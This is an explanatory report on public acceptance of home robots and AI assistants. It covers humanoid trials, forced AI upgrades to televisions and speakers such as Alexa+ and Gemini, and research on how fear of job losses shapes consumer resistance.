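Trying a humanoid can produce a more favourable view. *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* (Sørensen, 2025) reports a study in which nine Norwegian wheelchair users aged 27 to 78 spent time with EVE, a humanoid from 1X, in a hospital room furnished as a flat. EVE is 186 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and moves on three wheels, so it does not have to balance on legs. It tidied up, opened a bag of crisps and brought each person a drink in the way they needed it. It delivered one man's glass to a stand in front of his face, and held the bottle for one woman while she drank through a straw.

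A hidden operator controlled EVE throughout, and participants learned this only at the end. In the last part of the session, they also knowingly called an operator for a task of their choice, such as picking something up from the floor.

About a week later, all but one said EVE's abilities had impressed them, and all said they would trust it. Half thought it was too large, while others liked that it could reach high cupboards. All but one liked its humanlike appearance, but most did not want it to look more human. Seven had no privacy concerns. An earlier review of research on humanoid assistive robots, which the University of Agder has summarised, found much the same. Most people thought the robots were large, awkward and slow, few wanted them to look very human, and few worried about privacy.

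The participants wanted EVE to fetch and carry, but those who needed personal care said it could never fully replace human carers because it could not manage tasks such as fitting a breathing mask or a catheter. One woman who needed help round the clock could be without a person only for very short periods. The participants thought a robot would be useful between carers' visits, and seven of the nine thought it would give them more freedom. One also welcomed having fewer people around, because being pleasant to assistants all day was tiring.

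These nine had agreed to test a robot, knew more about technology than most people, and met EVE once, so their approval does not contradict the panel's refusal. The panel may have been comparing a humanoid with assistive robots that already worked for them, while the Norwegians were comparing it with waiting for someone to come and help.

A Chiba University survey in Japan found most respondents cautiously open to home-care robots. The country expects to be short of about 570,000 care workers by 2040. The survey's main results come from 1,122 potential users and 83 robot developers, about a quarter of the 4,890 people surveyed. People who like robots were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate this openness.

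People under 65 were the most willing to use a care robot, for themselves or for a relative, though they are on average the furthest from needing one. Women were slightly more willing than men, whereas in Europe men were more willing. People who followed news about robots or wanted to try new ones were also more willing. Developers thought mainly about safety and privacy. Supporters in both groups wanted to take part in developing the robots.

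About 80% of users would share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% would share it with robot companies. People might therefore resist a care robot less if it came from a hospital or local authority than if it came from its maker.

Most people in Hexagon's survey wanted a human in care roles, and Radka's participants preferred a person to either a humanoid or a special-purpose robot for help with eating, dressing and cooking. For help with medication, getting around and stairs, they preferred a person to the humanoid but not to the special-purpose robot.

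A robot can provide companionship without being able to lift anything. New York State's Office for the Aging has given hundreds of older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that starts conversations and suggests activities. In August 2023 the office reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users, who interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day. The office was assessing its own programme and did not compare users with similar people who had no robot, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was due to ElliQ and how much to the attention that came with it. The frequent use is better evidence that people accepted the robot. But ElliQ cannot fall on anyone or help them dress, so its success is weak evidence that people would accept humanoids.

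### The case for the human form

Makers of humanoid robots argue that homes already suit human bodies. Stairs, door handles, cupboards and washing machines are built for people with legs and hands, so a humanoid could in principle do every household job without changes to the house. Figure has presented household help and elder care as markets of billions of people. Elon Musk has promised even more for Optimus. In a clip on HRI Podcast's *The New Humanoids* (2024), he calls it a companion that could teach and babysit children.

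Another argument for a humanoid is that it would save space. An article in UnHerd points out that a factory has room for a different machine for each job, but homes are more cramped. Eight special-purpose robots would fill a small flat. A humanoid could also save money if it cost less than all the machines it replaced and did each job about as well. Radka and colleagues did not tell participants what either option would cost or how much room it would need, so people who thought special-purpose robots were cheaper were guessing.

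Some in the industry are sceptical about humanoids in the home. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, told Vincent, for the Harper's article, of doubts that they would be in homes in the foreseeable future. The International Federation of Robotics has suggested that useful and widely accepted home androids may be 20 years away, according to Robohub's *Humanoid home robots are on the market*. The Association for Advancing Automation's *How Human Does a Humanoid Robot Need to Look?* says the human form suits human tasks in human settings but is not the best form for every job. A home could instead have a general-purpose robot of another shape, such as an arm on a wheeled base, which could do many tasks without a legged robot's risk of falling.

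More pictures and questionnaires will not settle the dispute. A useful trial would recruit people who need daily help and lend each household a humanoid and a set of special-purpose devices of the same total cost, each for some months and in random order. The researchers would record which tasks each option completed, how many hours of human help it saved and how often someone had to step in when it failed. Each household would then choose which to keep. If most kept the humanoid, the objections that Radka's participants raised would seem to have come from unfamiliarity, whereas a preference for the devices would mean that makers had to justify the humanoid design.

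Measuring safety takes a much larger trial, because serious injuries should be rare. If robots work for N hours without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N per hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that a humanoid causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours would take three million hours without one, or about a year in 1,000 homes at eight hours a day. Even if nobody was hurt in Tau's roughly 200 cleanings, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury in 67 visits.

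## Forced deployment: AI features that owners did not choose

Many people have found a new AI assistant on a television or speaker they already owned. This is an example of forced deployment, in which a company adds an AI feature or device without the user's choice, or leaves no practical way to refuse or remove it. Standard models of acceptance assume that consumers choose, but psychologists have a separate theory about people who lose a choice.

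### Reactance

In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the American psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people who lose a freedom they expected to have feel an urge to get it back, which he called reactance. Suppose the owner of a television expects to choose the icons on its home screen, and an update adds one that the owner cannot delete. The owner gets angry and tries to restore the old screen by searching the menus, disconnecting the television from the internet or complaining to the maker. If none of this works, the owner may come to dislike the maker as well as the icon.

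Forced changes do not always provoke reactance. Someone who never expected to control the home screen loses no freedom when another icon appears. Brehm also argued that reactance grows with the importance of the lost freedom, so an unwanted icon should annoy people less than a change in who receives their voice recordings.

Losing an option can also make it more attractive. After Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, Mazis, Settle and Leslie (1973) found that shoppers there rated them more highly than did shoppers in Tampa, who could still buy them. People who miss an old voice assistant may likewise remember it as better than it was, which would make their complaints about the new one harder to interpret.

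Some people come to like a restriction that takes away a choice. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told participants that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Participants who read that the government would definitely lower the limits liked the idea more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it would probably do so liked it less. People seem to accept a restriction that is certain but resist one they might still prevent. If so, a company that hesitates to impose a feature could anger owners more than one that sets a date.

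### The railway experiment

For the most detailed test of forced use, Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach approached 4,000 customers of the Dutch national railway and received 1,150 usable answers. *De invloed van gedwongen gebruik van technology-based self-service* (2011) gives the full results, which they first published in English in 2008 as *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service*.

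Each person read a scenario about either buying a ticket or getting travel information, and the researchers decided at random which version each person read. In some versions the customer could use only a machine at the station, or only the internet. In others the customer had two options, or could choose among the machine, the internet and a member of staff. About half of the people without a choice read that they could turn to an employee as a fallback. Everyone then rated the self-service and the railway from 1 to 7:

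| What people rated | No choice | No choice, staff as fallback | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service, for tickets | 2.48 | 2.89 | 3.55 | 3.78 |
| Railway, for tickets | 2.66 | 3.73 | 4.36 | 5.04 |
| Self-service, for travel information | 2.59 | 3.01 | 3.58 | 3.65 |
| Railway, for travel information | 3.15 | 4.02 | 4.79 | 5.09 |

Ticket buyers without a choice, counting those with and without the fallback together, rated the railway 1.22 points lower than those with two options (d ≈ 0.89), about four times the average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found. A third option raised ratings much less than the second, and it made no difference whether the two options included a counter or were both self-service. People apparently wanted an alternative, even if it was another machine. This suggests that a speaker company could avoid much of the resentment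 by keeping its old assistant available.

According to the 2008 abstract, the fallback offset the harm, but the figures above show that it did so only partly. Among ticket buyers, the fallback recovered 1.07 (63%) of the 1.70 points that the railway lost by offering no choice instead of two options. It recovered only 38% of the loss in the rating of the self-service itself.

The results also support the idea that blame spreads to the company. Reinders and colleagues reason that people who did not choose a service feel less responsible for what happens, and so blame the provider when it fails. Ticket buyers' opinion of the railway was a much stronger predictor of whether they would recommend it than their opinion of the self-service was (standardised weights of 0.66 and 0.11). It was also a better predictor of whether they would switch to another form of transport. People who had used a lot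 of self-service rated the ticket machines and website slightly higher than others did (3.28 against 3.08), but they thought no better of the railway, so being comfortable with technology evidently does not make customers more forgiving of the company.

People's intention to switch depended on what they stood to lose. Among ticket buyers, it averaged 3.99 without a choice and 2.59 with two options. Among people who wanted travel information, the averages were 3.11 and 2.59. Ticket buyers had more to lose because they can't travel without a ticket, whereas someone who dislikes the information screen can ask another passenger.

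All of these are reactions to a written scenario, so people may overstate their intention to leave the railway, especially if their alternative is a long drive. Still, random assignment makes it clear that the lack of choice caused the lower ratings, which complaints from real customers cannot establish.

*Mandatory use of technology-based self-service* (Reinders, Frambach and Kleijnen, 2015) found that people who knew the service well reacted more negatively than novices. If the same is true in the home, owners who have spent years building routines around a voice assistant may be the most likely to resent its replacement.

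Experiments with algorithms have mostly tested smaller losses of freedom than forced deployment. INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Autonomy Violations and the Coming AI Backlash*, by four marketing professors, describes people who moved away from the option they liked best once they believed their past choices made their next one predictable. They felt less threatened when the researchers called their choices "consistent" rather than predictable. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) found that unsolicited advice against people's preferred option could push them further towards it. In both cases people could ignore the machine, and they did not lose a product that already worked.

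Workplace research comes closer to studying forced replacement. Heidenreich and Talke (2020) treat mandated innovations as the norm in organisations and examine how they provoke resistance and opposition. The comparison with the home is limited, though, because employees are paid to put up with new software, while speaker owners bought the device themselves.

### Ways of forcing

Companies can push people into using AI without removing the choice entirely. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of this from 53 programs and apps over four months, starting in September 2024. The examples came from their own screens and from colleagues, relatives, friends and social media followers. They included only features that the companies presented as AI, in software that had previously worked without generative AI.

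The collection covers software, not household appliances. Its examples come from software that the researchers and their acquaintances happened to use, so the researchers give no counts or percentages. The examples show which methods companies use, but not how common each one is.

Some companies turn AI features on by default. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and viewers could turn this off for individual videos but apparently not for all of them at once. Some features are also hard to remove. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the chat list, even for people who never wrote to it.

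A company can also take away or weaken an older option. In WhatsApp, the search bar for contacts now also sends people to Meta's AI assistant. Amazon removed an option from a home device in a change that had nothing to do with AI. In *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers*, Keverenge (2026) reported in October that owners of several older models could no longer control the wired audio socket by voice, though it still worked and they could control it through the app.

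Repeated prompts wear people down gradually. Photoshop showed users a pop-up about generative AI, then suggested the same feature again after they closed it. Many apps offer a button such as "maybe later" but no way to decline a feature for good.

In January 2025 Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 software and raised the price of personal subscriptions by 43% and family subscriptions by 30%. That October Australia's competition regulator sued the company, accusing it of hiding a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million subscribers, who could find it only by starting to cancel. Many of these customers did not know they had this option. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds.

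Beignon and colleagues point out that users generally know they are using AI, so nobody is deceiving them in the ordinary sense. They object that powerful companies are manufacturing demand for a technology that harms the environment. Julie Carpenter, a human-AI interaction researcher interviewed in *Not everyone wants to use AI* (Bekele, 2025), calls such integrations a form of "consent collapse." Neither source measures how users feel about these integrations, and Beignon and colleagues leave that question to future work.

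### Televisions and speakers

The main cases in the home differ in whether owners could refuse the change and whether they could reverse it:

| Change | Could owners refuse it? | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon ends a setting that kept voice recordings off its servers (March 2025) | No | No |
| LG adds a Copilot icon to televisions (December 2025) | No | LG promised a way to delete it |
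| Amazon moves Prime members to Alexa+ (from December 2025) | No | Yes, by voice command |
| Google replaces Assistant with Gemini (October 2025 to August 2027) | Only until 2 August 2027 | Not officially |

The first change affected the fewest people. On three Echo models, American owners could have the speaker turn their speech into text and send only the text to Amazon. Amazon e-mailed the owners who used this setting that it would end on 28 March 2025, explaining that its generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. It moved them to a setting under which it does not save recordings after processing them, and did not offer a new opt-out. Their recordings now left the house, and they had to trust Amazon to delete them.

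After an update in December 2025, owners of LG televisions found a Copilot icon with no apparent way to delete it. The change was technically trivial, but a Reddit post about it received more than 36,000 upvotes, according to Dataconomy (2025). Chris De Maria, a spokesman for LG in the United States, replied that the icon was only a shortcut to Microsoft's website, and that the microphone would not work there unless the user gave permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *LG responds swiftly to user backlash*, he said that LG "respects consumer choice" and would let users delete the icon, but gave no date.

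De Maria had already defended the icon to Tom's Hardware as a matter of "accessibility and convenience." This defence and the assurance about the microphone addressed the fear that the television was listening, but not the objection of people who wanted to decide what was on their own screen. Brehm's theory would predict such a large reaction to a mere shortcut, since the icon took almost nothing from owners except control.

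Amazon first offered Alexa+, a version of its assistant that can hold a conversation, in March 2025 to people who opted in. Then, in late December, it told subscribers to Prime, its paid membership scheme, by e-mail that their devices would upgrade automatically. PiunikaWeb (2025) quotes the message as saying that the upgrade "won't require any action from you." TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* reports that members could not decline in advance, but they could switch back to the old version afterwards.

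To return to the original Alexa, owners only had to say "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus," according to the technology site Android Authority. Some had complained about the new voice and slower responses. One owner reported going back to Alexa+ because so many advertisements appeared after the switch. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* states that the device returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode turned on. In this mode, the speaker listens briefly for another request without waiting for its wake word, so owners who want the old speaker exactly as it was also have to turn this setting off.

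Google, by contrast, let owners decide when to switch but gave them no simple way back. In August 2025 it announced in *Gemini for Home* that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on existing speakers and displays over time. That October Anish Kattukaran, who leads Google's home products, told owners that "we haven't always gotten it right" and promised to earn back their trust. Owners could then ask for early access to Gemini.

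Once a home switches from Assistant to Gemini, it can't switch back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. The change applies to the whole household and to compatible devices that they add later, so one person can make a permanent decision for everyone by tapping a notification. By June 2026, some owners had found Gemini slow and unpredictable and wanted Assistant back. *Hate Gemini on Google Home?* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a laborious workaround for them.

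Owners will soon lose the choice of when to switch from Google Assistant to Gemini. *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) reported in November that Google will retire Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027. *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) described owners' options as upgrading or moving to newer hardware. Google's newer hardware will also use Gemini, so owners who want to avoid it will have to change brands or stop using the speaker's voice assistant.

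Some of the reluctant switchers are pleased. Steele (2026) writes in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* that reactions to Gemini had been mostly complaints, but one owner who gave in to stop the notifications had expected it to be horrible and was impressed by how quickly it turned the lights on and off. Steele thinks a recent update may have helped. The experiment by Laurin and colleagues suggests another explanation, that people view a change more favorably once they know it is coming anyway. A few Reddit posts are not enough to tell whether the assistant improved or owners resigned themselves to it.

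### Meters and locks

People have more power over forced deployment when a parliament or court can intervene. Households had just as little say at first in two older disputes, over energy meters and apartment building doors, though not both involved AI.

In 2008 the Dutch government proposed putting smart electricity and gas meters in every home. The meters would send the network operator electricity readings every 15 minutes, and these could reveal when people were at home or asleep. Anyone who refused a meter would have risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. The Dutch consumers' association commissioned a legal study from Tilburg University, which concluded that compulsory meters would violate the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. The senate rejected the compulsory scheme in April 2009. Cuijpers and Koops, who wrote the legal study, describe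 the case in *Smart Metering and Privacy in Europe* (2013).

The government returned with a voluntary version, which the senate approved in 2011. Households could refuse the meter, or accept it and tell the operator not to read it remotely. The large-scale roll-out began in 2015, and by the early 2020s the Dutch had passed the European Union's target of 80% of homes without threatening anyone with prison. This does not prove that the right to refuse won people over, because nobody can tell how many would have resisted a compulsory meter. Installation also remained the default, since the operator offered each household an appointment and the household had to say no.

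Tenants who refuse a landlord's device may have to move out. In Hell's Kitchen, Manhattan, a landlord installed an entrance lock that tenants opened with a smartphone app. One tenant, aged 93, could not use it. The tenants sued, and in a May 2019 settlement the landlord agreed to give a physical key to any of them who wanted one.

In 2018, the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a complex of about 700 flats in Brooklyn, asked the state housing agency for permission to install face recognition at the entrances. More than 130 tenants filed an objection, and the owner dropped the plan in November 2019. In 2021, New York City passed a law that requires landlords to get tenants' consent before a keyless entry system collects their data.

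The physical key serves the same purpose as the staff member in the railway experiment, but it restores the old option completely. The tenants also had advantages that owners of Echo speakers lack. They had a single landlord, they could meet in the lobby, and an agency or a court could stop the project. Echo owners do not know one another and can do little together except complain online.

### The case for defaults

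LG's appeal to convenience is a short version of the best argument for automatic upgrades. People rarely look for new features, and many would like a better assistant if they tried it, so a company that waits for them to ask will leave most of them with a worse product. Steele's convert is an example. Consumer Reports also gives the argument some support, calling Alexa+ a big step forward, particularly for controlling a smart home, although its reviewer ran into strange glitches.

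Amazon's usage figures appear to show that the upgrade worked. The company told GeekWire that tens of millions of customers were using Alexa+ and that engagement was two to three times higher than with earlier versions. In March 2026, an Amazon representative told Modern Retail (2026) that customers were talking to Alexa twice as much as before and completing three times as many purchases on their devices. Use was still growing rather than levelling off after the novelty passed. At least in absolute numbers, these figures count against PiunikaWeb's guess that Amazon made the upgrade automatic because too few people wanted it.

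The usage figures are weaker evidence that owners prefer Alexa+. Many early users had opted in, so they were probably more enthusiastic than the people Amazon upgraded later. Owners also talk to the speaker more when they have to repeat a request. The purchases are more convincing because people spent money on them, but they reflect Amazon's gain as much as the owner's. None of these figures shows how many households went back to the old Alexa.

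People are also considerably more likely to end up with an option when it is the default, according to a meta-analysis of 58 studies (d = 0.68; Jachimowicz et al., 2019). They may welcome the default, fail to notice it or not bother to change it. High use after an automatic upgrade is therefore partly due to the upgrade being automatic.

Opt-in and opt-out figures together can set limits on the true level of demand. Let p be the share of owners who would prefer the new assistant after trying both. If switching takes some effort, and people who bother to switch know what they like, then

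share who opt in and stay ≤ p ≤ 1 − share who opt out

Suppose 20% of owners requested a new assistant when it was optional, and 5% switched back when it was installed automatically. The share who prefer it is then somewhere between 20% and 95%. The range is wide because most people keep whatever they are given, and a company that reports only the 5% is presenting the highest estimate in that range. If many owners do not know they can switch back, 95% is too high even as an upper limit.

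Amazon could narrow the range with an experiment on its own customers. It could upgrade a random half of the households that have not yet switched and leave the rest on the old Alexa. After three months, it could ask everyone to choose between the two on the same screen, with neither preselected. If the upgraded households chose Alexa+ much more often, the default would have helped people discover something they liked, although habit might explain some of the difference. If most of the upgraded households went back to the old Alexa, the usage figures would have been misleading. Google can still run such a test before August 2027, but only if it lets people return to Assistant.

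A right to refuse may also harm companies less than they fear. An INSEAD Knowledge article describes research in which people disclosed more personal information when they had an explicit option to withhold it. The research concerned privacy rather than assistants, but the finding is consistent with the Dutch experience with meters.

### Complaints and lost customers

Complaints about forced AI are easy to find, but it is hard to estimate lost sales from them. The Reddit post got 36,000 upvotes in a forum called "mildlyinfuriating," where people could upvote it whether or not they owned an LG television. LG sells more than 20 million televisions a year, so even 36,000 owners would be less than 0.2% of one year's buyers. But most annoyed owners never post anything. TechRadar's *We're definitely beta testing this technology* found opinion of Alexa+ mixed, and online comments can't support a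 stronger conclusion than that.

None of the three companies has published how many customers left because of these changes. The number might be low even if many people were angry, because switching is expensive. People in the railway experiment could at least imagine taking the car, but someone with four Google speakers, a doorbell and a thermostat would have to replace several devices to avoid Gemini, and the obvious alternative is Amazon, which has also upgraded its customers.

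The clearest measured commercial loss from a forced change to a home product comes from a case without AI. In May 2024 the speaker company Sonos replaced its app with a new one that lacked familiar functions, such as alarms and sleep timers, and often worked badly. Owners could not go back, and in August Sonos said that restoring the old app would make the problems worse. Its revenue for July to September was 16% lower than a year earlier, which the company attributed partly to the app and partly to a weak market. Its chief executive left in January 2025.

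Sonos shows that a forced change can drive customers away, but people who owned its products lost both a choice and a working product, and it is impossible to tell from the sales figures how much each loss mattered. An unwanted icon on a television leaves the television working. Gemini lies somewhere in between, because owners who found it slow lost some of what they had paid for. If malfunction caused most of Sonos's losses, Google can limit its own by making Gemini faster before August. If the lack of choice caused them, letting owners return to Assistant would help more than making Gemini faster.

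## Fear of job losses and consumer resistance

Some people resist robots and AI-enabled devices because of job displacement, the loss of paid work to machines. They may fear for their own jobs, feel concern for other workers, or be angry at a company that cuts its staff, though pollsters often record these feelings as a single worry. The feelings may affect purchases differently. Someone who expects to lose a job may put off every large purchase, including a robot vacuum, while someone who is angry at a company may just buy from its competitor.

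### How many people expect job losses

Most Europeans and Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the 2024 Eurobarometer interviews, 66% thought that robots and AI would eliminate more jobs than they created, but 62% viewed them favourably in the workplace, so at least 28% held both views. The share expecting a net loss was eight points lower than in 2017, which means this fear had eased after a period of falling comfort with robots at work. Respondents were divided on using robots and AI more widely outside the workplace, with 48% in favour and 43% against.

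American polls are more recent and show the fear growing. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of adults in March 2026 expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026) reports that the rise was steepest among people under 30, from 61% to 73%. In a poll by Bentley University and Gallup, described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs within a decade. Eurobarometer's interviews ended in May 2024, before most of this rise, so Europeans may have become more worried since.

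Far fewer people worry about losing their own job than expect AI to reduce jobs overall. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs overall (71% and 73%), so at least four in ten employed people expected losses but were not concerned about their own job. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine it hurting them. She may be right, but the two answers are compatible, since AI could reduce the number of jobs while most workers kept theirs.

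*Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports on a survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and YouGov, in which Americans expected robots to start taking jobs within five years, though not their own. Most would be comfortable with robots in a grocery shop's stock room or loading dock, where customers do not see them, but only 39% would be comfortable with robots at the self-checkout. Since self-checkout machines have already replaced many cashiers, this discomfort may have more to do with meeting a robot than with jobs. If so, it could extend to homes, where people would often see the robot.

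*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Shah, 2024) drew on a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. More of them saw potential benefits than potential costs from technologies such as robots and AI for their safety and comfort, their pay and their freedom to decide how they work. The survey included only people with jobs, so it left out anyone automation had already put out of work.

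Fear for jobs has not stopped Americans from using AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points in a year, while the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% and the share who had never used an AI tool fell from 33% to 27%. Generation Z, the most familiar with these tools, was also the most pessimistic, with 81% expecting fewer jobs. Some of these people may use AI because they fear for their jobs and want to keep up. That motive hardly applies to a robot vacuum, so the polls are weaker evidence about household devices.

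### Losing a job to a person or to a machine

People judge job replacement differently when the job is their own. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine an employer replacing workers with either other people or robots or software. As outside observers, 67% preferred human replacements, according to Workplace Insight (2019). Only 40% preferred a human replacement when they imagined their own job was at risk, so most would rather lose it to a machine. The 27-point gap is a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions.

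Granulo and colleagues found that people imagining their own job loss reported more anger, frustration and sadness when the replacement was human, while observers reported more of these feelings when it was a robot. They explain this reversal by self-threat, meaning damage to a person's sense of worth. A worker who loses a job to another person may conclude that the newcomer is better, but is less likely to make that comparison with a robot. Observers have no pride at stake and may think only about who ends up with the job. If a person gets it, someone is still earning a wage.

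Study participants thought losing a job to a robot threatened their economic future more than losing it to another person, presumably because other employers could buy the same robot. Christoph Fuchs told the Technical University of Munich (2019) that people who lose their jobs to robots will need new skills more than a boost to their self-esteem.

Granulo and colleagues found that people object more to machines when someone else's job is at stake than when their own is. A person choosing a household robot is nearly always thinking of someone else's job. If this preference carried over into shopping, concern for others would put off more buyers than fear for their own jobs. But the researchers asked who should get a job and did not ask what people would give up to protect one.

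Losing a job to AI may also change what people buy. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* describes experiments in which 41.8% of people who lost work to AI chose products with large logos, compared with 23.9% of those who lost it to a human. The researchers suggest that losing to AI threatens people's sense of control, which they try to restore with showy purchases. Those who lost to a human felt less sense of belonging and gave more to charity ($10.30 on average, compared with $7.19). Because the experiments compared two kinds of loss, they do not show whether people who lose work to AI buy more or less than people who keep their jobs. In practice, most people who lose their jobs would have less money, which probably affects whether they buy a $20,000 humanoid more than a desire for showy products does.

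### Prices, motives and fairness

Customers often rate a machine below a person even when it serves them equally well. *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2023) compared people's reactions to human staff and to real service bots, which include both physical robots and chatbots. The settings included coffee shops, hotel bookings and telephone services, according to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023). The researchers sometimes told participants that a chatbot was human. Believing they were dealing with a bot was enough to make people give lower ratings, whether or not they were right.

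Castelo and colleagues found that customers rated service from a bot lower because they took the bot as a sign that the firm was cutting costs at their expense. The difference disappeared when the firm shared its savings through lower prices. It reversed when the bot was clearly better than a person, as in one experiment where the bot answered every question much faster than a human.

Customers seem to have objected mainly to the firm keeping the savings, because the discount restored their ratings even though a cheaper coffee does nothing for a barista who has lost a job. Some may still have felt sorry for the barista and decided that the lower price was worth it.

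*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports a March 2022 survey experiment with 8,033 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a manufacturer's decision to introduce labour-saving technology was fair. The average was 3.23 among those who read a news story in which an employee says that up to 150 people will lose their jobs and the rest will have to accept lower pay. It was 3.68 among those who read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the effect size (d) is about 0.5.

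The remaining participants, two-thirds of the sample, each saw four tables with exact figures for jobs, wages and prices, which the researchers varied at random:

| What changed in the table | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Price of the product | 3.52 if it halved, 3.19 if it stayed the same |
| Number of jobs | Fairer when the firm cut fewer jobs or created more |
| Wages | Less fair when low-skilled pay fell more, but no fairer when high-skilled pay rose |
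| Type of product | No difference between cars, aircraft, smartphones and vaccines |

Price mattered most, although halving it raised the average fairness rating by only a third of a point (d of roughly 0.3). Magistro and colleagues suggest that people respond to prices because everyone is a consumer, whereas job losses fall on particular occupations. Even with no price cut, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant considered automation fair at every price in the experiment.

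Vague statements that prices "could" fall and that some jobs would appear improved fairness ratings more than halving the price did. People who read them probably imagined a better deal than the one in the tables, where the firm lost a net 33 workers on average. Advertisers could exploit this effect. However, the ratings don't measure purchases, and the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer people felt that AI threatened office work.

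Public opinion also depends on which tasks a firm gives to AI. In *Robots with hearts*, Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi ran four experiments on shops that use AI alongside human staff. People liked a brand less and thought it less ethical when the AI did the work that calls for empathy and the staff did the mechanical chores. The effect was stronger for small brands. This fits the preference for human carers in Hexagon's survey. Home robots should therefore meet less resistance if they do chores such as laundry and leave talking with patients to human carers.

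According to the American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as Better Than Humans*, advertising that claims AI is better than people can raise fears about human identity, lower trust in the brand and increase intentions to boycott it, especially among people who are already anxious about AI. It recommends describing AI as good at a particular task and not conscious. This is harder for the maker of a humanoid that is supposed to do everything a housekeeper does than for the maker of a vacuum cleaner.

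### Anger at companies

Layoffs can reduce a company's sales. Landsman and Stremersch (2020), in *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs*, examined 205 layoff announcements by car makers and found that sales fell afterwards. Advertising also became less effective, and buyers became more sensitive to price. Unlike most of the evidence on attitudes, these findings are based on actual purchases. But car makers often cut staff when demand is already weak, so it is difficult to know how much of the fall came from buyers' disapproval.

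Nine experiments with 5,568 participants in Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues' *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring* (2025) showed that consumers react more negatively when a firm moves work abroad than when it lays people off for other reasons, such as automation. The researchers also analysed layoffs in the European Union and responses in a large online community. They attribute the difference to a social contract, an unwritten expectation that firms will support members of their own society. Consistent with this, offshoring did more damage when the firm and most of its customers were domestic. Knowledge at Wharton's *Outsourcing vs. Offshoring* adds that people tend to see automation as inevitable or at least excusable. The car makers' losses may therefore overstate what a company would lose by replacing its staff with AI.

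A well-documented case of consumer anger over AI replacing workers is Duolingo, a language-learning app. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, circulated a memo making the company "AI-first." Duolingo would stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and teams could hire only if they could not automate more of their work, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). People on social media promised to boycott the app. In May von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI as replacing what employees do, and that the company was still hiring at the same speed. This reassurance was about employees, although the memo's most concrete threat had been to contractors. Willison (2025) quoted the message in *Luis von Ahn on LinkedIn* and found it hard to tell whether the protest threatened the business or came from a loud minority.

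Duolingo is a good test of anger because leaving costs little. The basic app is free, and rivals are a tap away, though some users would lose a long streak of daily lessons. The company's results since the memo were as follows:

| Quarter | Daily users | Growth over a year | Revenue growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | 34 million | about 60% | 41% |
| April to June 2025 (after the memo) | 48 million | 40% | 41% |
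| July to September 2025 | more than 50 million | 36% | 41% |
| April to June 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% | 18% |
| July to September 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% | 14% |

Von Ahn blamed the memo for part of the slowdown. He told investors that the company had expected daily users to grow 40–45% in the quarter after the memo, and that growth came in at 40% because "I said some stuff about AI" without enough context, according to a transcript published by AlphaStreet. If growth would otherwise have reached 45%, Duolingo lost about 1.7 million daily users to the backlash, or 3.5% of the total. That is the upper limit based on his account, and the real figure could be close to zero, since growth had already slowed to 49% in the quarter before the memo. Duolingo also stopped posting "edgy" jokes on social media, and von Ahn said the mood there improved.

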